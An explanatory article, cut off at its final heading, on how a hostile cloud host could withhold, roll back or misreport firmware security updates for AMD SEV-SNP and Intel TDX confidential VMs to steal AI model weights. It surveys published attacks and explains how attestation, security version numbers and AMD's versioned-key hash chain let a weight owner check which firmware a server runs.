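# How hostile data-centre hosts can withhold or roll back firmware security updates

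## Which security updates depend on the host?

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that keep data secret from the operator of the machine processing it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever administers the computer can then read it from memory. Cloud companies limit that risk with background checks, access audits and contracts, whereas confidential computing uses the chip itself to block access. This appeals to AI developers because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model. With confidential computing, a developer could in principle run its weights on rented servers without the servers' owner being able to take them. However, the protection depends on low-level software that has bugs.

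Suppose a developer (the weight owner) runs a model in a data centre in another country, on servers operated by another organisation (the host). The weights sit in confidential VMs, virtual machines that the processor shields from the rest of the server. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed six flaws in its TDX module, the software that enforces this shielding on recent Xeon server chips (Intel, 2026). Five of them threatened the secrecy of data. The most serious, rated 8.4 out of 10 for severity, required an attacker who controlled the hypervisor, as the host does in this example. The hypervisor is the program that creates virtual machines and divides the server's memory and processor time among them.

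Intel had a fix ready the same day. For two generations of Xeon, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists versions 1.5.20 and earlier of the TDX module as vulnerable and version 1.5.24 as the fix. But the weight owner controls only what runs inside its own virtual machines, and the module can't be replaced from there because the hypervisor loads it. Whoever runs the hypervisor therefore decides when to install the fix, even though they are also the party the flaws gave a way to attack.

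February was not unusual. In August, a further advisory from Intel (2026) listed three more flaws in the TDX module, affecting version 1.5.28 and earlier on the same two generations. A host that had installed 1.5.24 and then stopped updating was therefore running a module with known flaws again six months later. On the same day, Intel (2026) released new microcode for Xeon 6 chips to protect against an attacker in system management mode, a highly privileged mode in which BIOS code runs. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported over 200 Intel and AMD vulnerabilities, including critical ones in TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. A weight owner who signs a multi-year hosting contract should expect to depend on the host for many such updates.

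### What the processor protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) does the shielding. Intel SGX isolates part of a single application in what Intel calls an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which runs on AMD's EPYC server chips, each isolate a whole virtual machine. SGX is older than TDX, but TDX still needs it because an SGX enclave signs a TDX machine's reports to the outside world.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes what such a feature does and does not guarantee. The memory controller on the chip encrypts whatever the confidential VM writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor never holds, so a host that dumps the server's memory gets ciphertext. Hardware checks on memory accesses detect when the hypervisor swaps memory pages around or restores old contents. The confidential VM can also prove to a remote party what software it started with.

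AMD does not promise to keep the virtual machine running. The hypervisor still schedules it, supplies its memory, and can pause or kill it at any time. No chip can prevent this while someone else controls the power switch, and AMD does not try to. The host can likewise refuse an update, because it owns the machine and nothing in the processor can force it to install anything.

### The software that has to work

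The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must function correctly for the protection to hold. Intel counts the processor hardware, its microcode, the system firmware, the BIOS settings and certain platform software. The circuitry and the cryptographic keys fused into the chip are fixed at the factory. Most of the rest can change during a server's life, and there the flaws and the fixes both arise. The people who write these components are mostly not the people who install them:

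| Component | What it does | Who writes it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Starts the server; can also carry microcode and signed code modules | Server manufacturer, with parts from the chip vendor | Host |
| Security-processor firmware | On AMD chips, creates memory keys, launches confidential VMs and signs reports | AMD | Host |
| Microcode | Controls how the processor carries out instructions | Intel or AMD | Host |
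| TDX module | On Intel chips, stands between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs | Intel | Host |
| Operating system and model-serving software inside the confidential VM | Runs the model | Weight owner and its suppliers | Weight owner |

The weight owner can apply only the updates in the last row. These matter because some processor flaws need a change inside the confidential VM, and Intel has a separate status label for machines whose firmware is current but whose guest software still needs hardening. The weight owner depends on the host for all other updates. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, when a fix arrives through the BIOS, the platform owner has to upgrade the affected machines and reboot them. Some other fixes can be applied while the server runs, but only by the host.

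AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model because cloud providers control it, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains. Yet microcode and other components that the TEE needs usually arrive in a BIOS image. Vendors sign these components so that the chip rejects any that the host has altered. The host still controls whether a new component reaches the chip at all and, unless something else prevents it, which of the vendor's signed releases the chip receives.

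### Why the design treats the host as an attacker

Engineers who build confidential computing do not generally think cloud companies are dishonest. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, place the host outside the TCB because its software is large and has many points of attack, and they say explicitly that this implies no malice. Asad and colleagues likewise call the hostile hypervisor a worst-case specification. A chip that can withstand a malicious operator with full control of the hypervisor can also withstand a hacker who has broken into the hypervisor or an employee who abuses an administrator's password.

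A foreign data centre that holds model weights may be hostile, since the host might want the model for itself or a government might order it to help. Unlike a careless host, which patches late and at random, a hostile host can choose which flaw to leave open and can keep a few servers behind while it updates the rest. Its average patching speed is therefore poor evidence that the weights are safe. Their safety depends on the firmware version on the particular machines that hold them.

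Software updates also cannot protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as fault injection or probing the chip, which both Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. As Asad and colleagues point out, users who don't trust a company to operate the hypervisor must therefore still trust the same company, which controls the building, not to tamper with the hardware. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) add, in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, that the proof a TEE supplies to a remote user does not identify who operates the machine. Patching does protect against software attacks, which a host can carry out across many machines with little effort and without opening a case.

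### How a machine reports its version

A remote owner cannot walk up to the server and look at its firmware. It relies on attestation, a procedure in four steps.

1. The confidential VM asks the hardware for an attestation report. This contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the software present at launch, the versions of the TCB components, and a short field that the VM fills in itself. The VM can put a random number from the remote party in that field, which stops the host from replaying an old report.
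2. The processor's trusted components sign the report. On AMD chips the security processor does this with a key that derives from secrets fused into the silicon. On Intel chips an SGX enclave on the same server signs, and Intel calls the signed report a quote.
3. A verifier checks the signature against certificates that lead back to AMD or Intel, then compares the contents with what it expects. Any party can be the verifier, from any location. A weight owner would want one that the host does not control.
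4. The weight owner decides. It can send the weights to the data centre in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. A valid signature establishes that the report came from a genuine chip, but a genuine chip can produce one even if its firmware is two years old. Somebody has to set a minimum version and reject machines below it. Intel leaves that judgement to the party relying on the report.

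The comparison requires version numbers that a verifier can put in order, so vendors use security version numbers (SVNs). A vendor can raise a component's SVN when a release fixes a security hole and leave it unchanged when a release only improves performance, so two releases with the same SVN may still differ. A machine has more than one SVN. On two recent generations of EPYC, AMD reports four version values: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Newer chips add a fifth. A verifier has to check each value because one component can be current while another is out of date.

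### Three ways to keep a flaw open

A host that wants a vulnerable machine has three options, and they call for different defences.

Withholding a patch is the simplest attack, since the host only has to do nothing. It doesn't require breaking any cryptography, and the machine keeps producing accurate reports that show the old SVN. Intel's documentation describes an out-of-date status as relatively common after a new fix, because a cloud provider needs time to patch its whole fleet. In the first weeks after a disclosure, a host that refuses to patch produces the same reports as one that is slow, so attestation alone can't show whether the delay is deliberate. A weight owner can still set a deadline without knowing the reason for the delay.

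Version rollback means replacing a patched component with an older one that the vendor once signed. A signature check alone does not prevent this. Suppose a vendor signs a release with SVN 7 in January, learns of a flaw in March, and signs a corrected release with SVN 8. The January file has not changed, so its signature is still valid, and a chip that checks only the signature will accept either release. The signature establishes who made the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the vendor later found a flaw in it.

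*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) found that the security processor in AMD's early EPYC chips accepted any signed firmware, including older insecure versions, so an attacker could put vulnerable firmware on any of them. AMD could revoke the signing key to disown all the existing firmware, but the paper notes that the owner of a virtual machine would have had no way to check that a server was using firmware signed with the replacement key. There was a minimum-version setting, but the firmware itself enforced it, and an attacker who controlled the firmware could make it report any version. Worse, the key that identified the chip did not depend on the firmware version, so an attacker who extracted it once through an old flaw could keep using it for the life of the processor.

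Current AMD chips reject firmware older than a minimum called the committed version. Asad and colleagues note that a hypervisor can still roll back to any version above that minimum. Such a rollback should appear in the next report as a lower version number, so a weight owner that requests another report is in roughly the same position as when the host withholds a patch.

Version misreporting, in which the machine runs old firmware while the owner receives evidence of new firmware, is the most damaging of the three. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, state the requirement it violates: nobody should be able to fake the reported version, even an attacker who already runs code of their choice inside an outdated release of the security processor's firmware. A hostile host that withholds or rolls back a patch could become such an attacker, because the old flaw may let it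 control the firmware that writes the report. Vendors try to meet the requirement with versioned keys, which depend on both the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so that old firmware cannot sign as new. Shen and Qin extracted this secret from one generation of EPYC using only software, and an attacker who has it can sign as any version.

A host can mislead a VM's owner about security updates without forging a signature. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) describes a host that runs a confidential VM on a vulnerable server, moves it to a patched server just before it requests a report, and then moves it back. The report is authentic, and its version number is correct for the server that signed it. The owner wrongly concludes that the VM runs on a patched server, when it spends nearly all its time on the vulnerable one. The paper's remedy is to let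 a VM move only between machines that satisfy a version rule.

A host can always refuse to patch, so the system must show the weight owner when a host has refused and must prevent the host from passing off old firmware as new. The owner can then withhold the decryption key or move its business elsewhere, whatever reason the host gives for the delay. If the host can fake the firmware version, the owner will release the key to a vulnerable machine and have no reason to check again.

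## What can a host do with a machine it leaves unpatched?

A host that withholds a patch can do whatever the unpatched flaw allows. Between February 2025 and November 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed eight attacks on AMD's confidential VMs, and five flaws in Intel's TDX module, that a host can use without opening the server. Most of the AMD attacks let the host read the VM's memory, which holds the weights or the key that decrypts them.

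The table shows the control an attacker needs for each attack and what the attacker gains. AMD's EPYC 7003 server chips use the Zen 3 design, the 8004 and 9004 use Zen 4, and the 9005 uses Zen 5.

| Flaw or attack | What the host must control | What it gains | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode-signature flaw (CVE-2024-56161) | Administrator account on the server | Can load its own microcode, then read or alter the VM's data | EPYC 7001 to 9005 |
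| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Reads and writes memory, injects code, forges reports | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Changes how the VM's programs run | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and writes memory, forges reports | Confirmed on Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Reads and writes memory, forges reports | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
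| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reads and writes memory, alters the data behind reports | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Reads and writes memory, forges reports | Confirmed on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 suspected |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Reads processor registers, including a disk-encryption key | AMD EPYC |
| TDX migration flaw (CVE-2025-30513) | Hypervisor, and a VM that permits migration | Reads the VM's memory and alters its state | Intel Xeon with TDX |
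| Four other TDX flaws | Hypervisor or a malicious VM | Reads parts of the TDX module's own memory | Intel Xeon with TDX |

A host already has everything in the second column. It runs the hypervisor, holds the administrator account and installs the BIOS. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) put a modified BIOS on their test server, and SEV-SNP still started normally. The plug-in device that Mior needs can be a graphics card, which a server for AI models probably already contains.

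### Reading a running VM's memory

Six of these attacks switch on debug mode in a VM whose owner had left it off. Debug mode lets developers inspect a confidential VM while building software for it. On AMD chips, the hypervisor can then make the processor decrypt the VM's memory or write new contents into it. The attestation report records the setting, and a careful owner would not release a decryption key to a VM whose report showed debug mode on.

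On AMD chips, five of the six work by interfering with the security processor. SEV-SNP relies on a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The table can take up 16 GB on a large server, too much to fit on the chip, so AMD keeps it in ordinary memory and uses the table's own entries to protect it. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, point out that the table can't protect itself while the security processor is still filling it in. AMD added other barriers for that short period, but Schlüter and Shinde found a gap in them. They report on their website, *RMPocalypse*, that overwriting eight bytes is enough to compromise the whole table.

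Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior exploit the Infinity Fabric, the interconnect that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. On an ordinary server, the BIOS and hypervisor configure where the interconnect sends each request. Confidential computing treats both as untrusted, but they can still reconfigure the interconnect, according to XCA, the website of the ETH Zurich team that found these attacks. The security processor writes its protections to memory and relies on those writes arriving.

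Each attack breaks that assumption differently. Fabricked discards some of the writes during start-up, BreakFAST diverts them to the chip's internal control settings, and Mior sends them to a device that the host controls. Staleus makes the security processor work from outdated copies of memory instead of redirecting writes, according to XCA's *Staleus* (2026).

The attacks were reliable in the laboratory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that its attacks always succeeded, took 1 to 25 milliseconds and required no prior knowledge of the victim VM. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD's fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, so a machine with that fix can still be vulnerable. Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops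 the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

The sixth attack that ends in debug mode is on Intel chips. Google and Intel found the flaw in a joint review of version 1.5 of the TDX module, which had grown by 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, mainly to support live migration and one other new feature. Live migration moves a running VM from one server to another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious host on the receiving end could switch on debug mode while the VM's settings were still arriving. By then the owner has checked the VM on an honest server and given it secret data. A host can also act as both sender and receiver on a single machine, starting a migration that it never finishes and reading the VM's memory while the VM runs.

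The flaw affects only VMs whose settings permit migration, so the owner can defend against it without depending on the host. Swidowski and colleagues advise that, until hosts have fully deployed the fix, customers check the attestation report to confirm that migration is off.

Researchers have not demonstrated an interconnect attack on Intel chips, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's defences but found this infeasible because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They studied AMD partly because it had published more documentation and source code. Staleus, at least, does not apply to Intel's TDX, because TDX does not rely on a separate security processor.

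### Why a small leak is enough

A host that wants a model's weights may need to copy only the decryption key out of protected memory. If the owner delivered the weights in encrypted form, the host already has the encrypted files on its disks. The key is typically 32 bytes or less, while the weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

Skyfall shows how a host might steal data from a tenant's VM. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor leaves traces of the VM's saved state in its cache. They used these traces to recover the contents of registers, which hold the values a processor is working on, and in one test a disk-encryption key. The test was easier than a real theft because the team had altered the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A host can't alter a tenant's kernel this way without changing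 the fingerprint in the attestation report, but the researchers say it could instead use an existing technique for stepping through a VM a little at a time. Skyfall also exposed decrypted microcode and protected BIOS-level memory, according to the project's website, *SKYFALL*.

### Changing what the VM does

In StackWarp, the hypervisor changes an undocumented processor setting, which corrupts the stack pointer of a VM running on the same core. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue after it finishes a task, so an attacker who can shift it can change what the program does. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker can then recover a private key from one faulty signature, log in without the password, or run code in the VM's kernel. StackWarp doesn't read memory directly, but an attacker who controls the kernel can read whatever the VM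 can read, including the weights.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) describes an attack that applies where simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once, is on. A VM's owner can forbid multithreading in the policy that AMD's hardware fixes at launch. That should block the attack on an unpatched machine, with some loss of speed.

The microcode flaw gives the host control at a lower level. Google researchers found that the chip did not properly check signatures on new microcode, so an administrator could load microcode that AMD had never approved and change how the confidential VM's instructions run. AMD lists the result as a loss of confidentiality and integrity for the VM. On some chips, AMD's remedy combines new microcode, which blocks the attack, with new security-processor firmware, which lets a VM confirm the fix through attestation.

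### Getting the key with a forged report

A host can use a forged attestation report to obtain the weights without attacking the owner's VM. In one test described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), researchers copied the fingerprint of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's reports described the harmless software. *Mior* calls such reports valid because the security processor itself signs them. A weight owner who trusted one would send the decryption key to a VM that the host had written.

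The forged entry in that test was the software fingerprint. The firmware version is a separate entry, so a minimum-version policy could still reject the machine. To get past that policy, the host would also have to fake the version, for instance with the chip secret that Shen and Qin extracted.

### Which versions contain the fixes

For several of these flaws, AMD publishes the lowest version number that a verifier should accept. The numbers below are hexadecimal, as AMD prints them. The microcode row applies to the standard models of each chip.

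| Flaw | Component to check | EPYC 7003 | EPYC 9004 | EPYC 9005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode-signature flaw | SEV-SNP firmware | 0x18 | 0x17 | Firmware release 1.55.59 |
| StackWarp | Microcode | 0xDE | 0x56 | 0x51 |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP firmware | 0x1D | 0x1C | 0x05 |

If a host updated an EPYC 7003 server for the microcode flaw and then stopped, the server's reports would show firmware version 0x18, which is older than 0x1D, the version that fixes Fabricked. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 0x1D as the fix for one of BreakFAST's two flaws on the same chips. But a server at 0x1D may still be vulnerable to StackWarp, because that fix is in the microcode and the firmware version cannot be used to check whether it is installed.

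AMD lists new security-processor firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026, with BIOS-level fixes due later in the year. Intel fixed all five TDX flaws in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform.

### Why severity scores mislead

StackWarp, Fabricked and BreakFAST can each give the host control of a confidential VM, yet the flaws they exploit are scored as low or medium severity. Vendors rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp 3.2 under CVSS version 3.1 and 4.6 under version 4.0. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9, and Thomas-Krenn lists the same score for BreakFAST.

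CVSS gives a flaw a lower severity score if an attacker needs administrator rights to exploit it. This makes sense for most companies, because an intruder with those rights can already do great harm without another flaw. A hostile host has administrator rights from the start, so the score is lowered for an obstacle the host does not face.

StackWarp's score is low only partly because the attack requires administrator rights. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, it would score just 4.3 even if it required no privileges. The larger reason is that AMD rated the flaw as causing a slight loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although attackers can use it to recover a private key. If both losses were rated high and the administrator requirement stayed in place, the score would be 7.9.

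AMD's entry for Fabricked also lists no loss of confidentiality, but Schlüter and colleagues could read anything in the victim's memory. AMD seems to score only the immediate effect of a flaw, such as a corrupted pointer or a misrouted write, and not what an attacker can then do with it. Intel's migration flaw also requires control of the hypervisor, but Swidowski and colleagues list its score as 7.9.

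Some of the lower scores are reasonable. The other four TDX flaws score between 4.1 and 4.4, and they leak the TDX module's own memory rather than the tenant's. The worst of them exposes up to 8 KB of the module's working data, which would help an attacker prepare a more serious attack. But AMD's two scores for StackWarp fall on either side of 4.4, so a weight owner who relies on the score can't tell a flaw that helps an attacker prepare from one that can give an attacker control of a VM.

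Many organisations patch the flaws with the highest scores first, so a hostile host can also leave Fabricked for a later maintenance round and say it is following normal practice. A weight owner would do better to ask whether a host could use a flaw from the hypervisor or BIOS to reach the VM's memory or its attestation reports.

### Why a later patch does not repair the harm

An owner can't revoke stolen model weights the way they could change a stolen password, because a copy works as well as the original and the owner can't disable it remotely. Suppose a host leaves a machine open to Fabricked in May, copies the weights one night, and installs the fix in June. From then on, the machine's attestation reports accurately show that it is patched. The host now has the model, but to the owner it appears to have just installed the fix a month late.

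Changing the disk-encryption key afterwards doesn't help much either. It protects files the owner encrypts with the new key, but the host can keep the old encrypted files and open them with the old key. The owner can still withhold its next model from the host.

With versioned keys, an update from version 7 to version 8 gives the chip a new key for signing attestation reports but does not cancel the old one. A host that extracted the version 7 key before updating can keep signing reports as version 7, describing any software it wants, even without the original server. The stolen key works until verifiers stop accepting version 7, so a grace period for slow patchers also gives the host more time to use it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a way to run unauthorised code on the security processor that signs these reports, although the attack requires physical access.

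An owner who releases the decryption key only after receiving genuine proof of the patch therefore loses nothing to that flaw on that machine. If the owner releases the key first and asks for the patch later, they can't find out what happened in between.

However, waiting helps only with flaws that somebody has reported. The five TDX flaws were in the latest production release of the module when Google and Intel reviewed it, so even a fully updated host was running vulnerable software.

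### Has a host ever done this?

No public report describes a host using any of these flaws against a tenant. The evidence comes from vendors' reviews and researchers' attacks on their own test machines. Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited the five TDX flaws against Google's confidential-VM customers. That is somewhat reassuring about Google's cloud, but it doesn't cover other hosts, and a hostile host would be unlikely to publish an honest search of its own servers.

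SecurityWeek considered it unlikely that anyone would use StackWarp outside a laboratory. This seems right for a large cloud company, which would lose its customers if they discovered the attack, but is less convincing for a host whose government wants the model.

A victim would also see few signs of the theft, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and the host keeps the server's logs. Giersfeld and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that hosts have not tried.

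The experiments leave some doubt about how easily the attacks would work in a commercial data centre. The Mior team used a single processor and could not test older generations because it had no way to change their BIOS. A host has fewer such difficulties, since it chooses its own hardware and can practise on an identical server before a tenant arrives. It could also build on the code that researchers have published for several of the attacks, including RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior.

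## How can a processor prove which firmware version it runs?

With a versioned key, old firmware can still write a false version number in its attestation report, but the report's signature will not match that version. AMD adopted this design after researchers broke an earlier one in which the key never changed.

### The 2019 attack on AMD SEV

In the first version of SEV, on EPYC 7001 chips, each chip derived one endorsement key from a secret in its fuses, and AMD issued a certificate for that key. To start a confidential VM, its owner checked a chain of signatures from AMD's certificate down to a key on the server, then used that key to open an encrypted channel to the chip's security processor. The owner sent the disk-decryption key through this channel, so anyone with the endorsement key could impersonate the chip and receive the disk key.

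In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the endorsement keys of three EPYC chips. They used an old version of the security processor's operating system, whose flawed signature check let them load modified SEV firmware. This firmware read the security processor's private memory and copied the key. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the extracted keys, and anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

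AMD had already fixed the flaw, but because the chip had no rollback protection, a host could use a BIOS update to reinstall the flawed version on a patched server, sometimes remotely. About a year after other researchers reported flaws in the same software, Buhren and colleagues checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked the old signing key.

A stolen endorsement key also put VMs on other servers at risk. When SEV moved a VM, the sending server checked the receiving server's endorsement key and then encrypted the VM's memory for that server. An attacker with the key from any EPYC 7001 chip could pose as the receiving server and decrypt the memory, even if the sending server had no known flaws. Besides the key, the attacker needed only access to the sending server's management interface, which a host has, and a VM whose owner allowed migration.

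Buhren and colleagues concluded that no software update could fix this. For future chips, they proposed deriving the endorsement key from both the chip secret and the firmware version. Permanent code in the chip would combine the secret with the version of the security processor's operating system and pass on only the result. The operating system would then combine that result with the SEV firmware version. Old firmware would therefore get a different key, even if it reported a newer version number.

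### A chain that runs one way

AMD introduced a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) with SEV-SNP on the EPYC 7003. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any input into a fixed-length output. Computing H(x) from x is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from H(x).

Suppose firmware versions run from 0 to 7. The chip's root secret is s7, and each version's secret is the hash of the next version's secret:

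s(i−1) = H(s(i)), so s6 = H(s7), s5 = H(s6), and so on down to s0 = H(s1).

When the server starts, permanent code in the chip, called the boot ROM, reads the version number in the firmware's signed header. For version 3, it hashes the root secret, s7, four times to get s3. Before the firmware runs, the boot ROM blocks access to s7 and erases s6, s5 and s4.

| Firmware version | Hashes from the root secret | Secrets it can compute |
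|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | s7 to s0 |
| 4 | 3 | s4 to s0 |
| 3 | 4 | s3 to s0 |
| 0 | 7 | s0 only |

Version 3 can hash its secret, s3, to get s2, then s1, then s0. To get s4, it would have to find an input whose hash is s3, which is not feasible. If version 3 has a flaw that version 4 fixes, a host that exploits the flaw can sign as versions 0 to 3 but not as version 4. An owner who insists on version 4 is therefore safe from this attack, even if the host fully controls the old firmware.

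On a real chip, the EPYC 7003, versions run from 0 to 255 and the root secret is 32 bytes long, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, so firmware at version 3 depends on the result of 252 hashes. The boot ROM sets a hardware latch that stops later software from reading the secret out of the fuses until the next power cycle.

In AMD's chain, unlike in the 2019 proposal, newer firmware can compute older secrets. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains that the purpose is to let a machine carry secrets forward from an earlier version. Suppose a VM encrypts a file with a key that depends on version 3, and the host then installs version 4. Version 4 can recompute the old key, but if the two versions had unrelated secrets, the VM would lose access to its file. This barely weakens security, since firmware that can already sign as version 4 gains almost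 nothing by signing as version 3.

The firmware derives each version's signing key from that version's link in the chain, in a further step. As Asad and colleagues explain, someone who steals the signing key for one version can't use it to compute the key for any other. Someone who steals a link can compute the keys for that version and every older one, but not for newer ones.

### Combining several components

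Shen and Qin reverse-engineered how the EPYC 7003 combines the versions of its firmware components into one key:

1. The boot ROM hashes the root secret down to the link for the bootloader's version.
2. It puts a block of zeros in front of that link, hashes the result once more, and gives this to the bootloader as a starting secret.
3. The bootloader uses the starting secret as the top of a new chain. It hashes down to the link for the SEV-SNP firmware's version, adds the zeros and hashes again.
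4. A third chain adds the microcode version in the same way.

Each component also receives the link just below its own version, from which it can compute the secrets of older versions.

The zeros keep the chains separate. If the boot ROM left them out, the SEV-SNP firmware's chain in the small example would start from H(s3), which is s2, under bootloader version 3, and from H(s2), which is s1, under bootloader version 2. If that firmware were at version 5, two steps from the top, a server with bootloader 3 would arrive at s0. But a host with a flawed bootloader 2 could also get s0 by hashing s1 once, and could then sign as though it had the newer bootloader. With the zeros, the starting secret for bootloader 3 does not appear in the first chain, so this shortcut doesn't work.

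The final key depends on every component's version, so a host can't make up for an old bootloader by installing new SEV-SNP firmware. It also can't hide one outdated core among updated ones, because AMD defines the microcode version as the lowest patch level on any core.

However, the chain depends on the version number in the firmware's header, not the firmware's contents. If an attacker got the boot ROM to accept their own code labelled as version 200, the chip would give that code the secret for version 200. Code labelled as version 255 would receive the root secret itself. The proof therefore relies on the boot ROM's signature check and the protection of the root secret. Shen and Qin extracted that secret from the EPYC 7003.

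Shen and Qin discuss an alternative that hashes the firmware's contents into the key, as the DICE industry standard does. Tampered firmware would then get the wrong key, whatever its label. But newer firmware could no longer compute older secrets, and AMD could no longer ship several releases under the same SVN.

### How AMD certifies a version

To check the signature on a firmware report, a verifier needs the public key for that chip and firmware version. It sends AMD's key server the chip's identifier and the version of each component, and receives a certificate that lists them and contains the key. If firmware at version 3 writes version 4 in its report, the verifier fetches the certificate for version 4, and the signature doesn't match.

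AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains that the server generates each certificate on request. AMD must therefore keep a record from which it can derive the keys of every chip. Customers can request certificates for versions that AMD has not released yet, so they don't have to wait on the day of an update. This is safe because a certificate contains only the public half of the key, and the chip can't produce the private half until it runs the new firmware.

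The key server will also certify old versions. If a request leaves out a component's version, the server defaults to zero, and AMD lists no error for an outdated version. Certificates last seven years. Buhren and colleagues suggested that AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws, but under the present interface a vulnerable machine can still have a valid certificate.

Some cloud companies prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using. AMD offers them a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which it derives from a seed it keeps for each company. AMD encrypts the key material for one chip at one TCB version, and the cloud company loads it onto that chip. A signature with this key is as good evidence of the firmware version as a signature with the chip's own key, but Asad and colleagues note that the certificate does not identify the chip. The hypervisor can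 prevent a VM from using the chip's own key, so a weight owner who wants to track individual machines needs the host's agreement.

### Four versions in one report

An AMD attestation report gives the TCB version four times. Each entry contains the full set of component versions, but they describe different things:

| Field | What it records | What a verifier can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The version that the firmware used to derive the signing key | The signer had the secret for this version or a newer one |
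| Current | The versions loaded when the VM requested the report | What is running now, if the firmware is trustworthy |
| Committed | The oldest version that the host can restore while the server runs | Whether the host can still undo an update, if the firmware is trustworthy |
| Launch | The current version when the VM started on this server or arrived from another | Whether the VM began on older firmware, if the firmware is trustworthy |

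Only the reported version affects the signature. A host that controls firmware version 3 could write version 4 in the other three fields, leave the reported version at 3, and produce a report with a valid signature. A verifier that checked only the current version would accept it. The verifier therefore has to apply its minimum to the reported version. If the reported version meets that minimum, the other fields are credible too, because they come from firmware without a known flaw.

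The reported version can be older than the current one for innocent reasons, such as when the host is still trying out an update. In AMD's example, a server starts with firmware 1.51.1 and then loads 1.51.21 without restarting. The new firmware is provisional at first, so the host can either commit to it or go back to 1.51.1 if something goes wrong. Until the host commits, the signing key cannot be for a version newer than the committed one, so reports still carry the old security version even though the new firmware is running.

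After a host commits to a firmware update, verifiers may not have the new certificates yet. The host can therefore set the reported version back to an older one, so that reports keep using the old key until its customers are ready. The firmware rejects any value higher than the committed version, so a host can make a machine look older than it is but not newer. The host can also tell the firmware to leave out the signature, in which case the verifier has nothing to check and should reject the machine.

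A hostile host might leave an update uncommitted so that it can return to the flawed version later. Running VMs are supposed to survive both the update and the rollback. The host could load the fixed firmware, let the VM collect a report that shows the fixed version as current, and then restore the flawed firmware while the VM holds the model's weights. A verifier that checks the reported version would not release the key, because the host never committed the update.

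After a commit, the firmware refuses to load an earlier version. Under AMD's specification, the only older version that the firmware will accept during operation is the committed one, so the rule for provisional updates is narrower than Asad and colleagues suggest. The host must also commit to the firmware it is running before it can install anything newer, so it can't collect old versions to choose from.

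The launch version matters because a live update does not restart the VM. If the VM started on flawed firmware, the host could have compromised it before installing the fix. The current and reported versions would both look up to date, but the launch version would be old. A recent launch version is not conclusive either, because the firmware running at launch recorded it, and a host with full control of that firmware could in principle have falsified the number. Starting a new VM after the update avoids the problem.

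Newer AMD reports also list which security mitigations were active when the VM started and which are active now. According to Asad and colleagues, a verifier can use these entries to tell whether a machine has applied a particular mitigation or only runs newer firmware.

### How Intel does it

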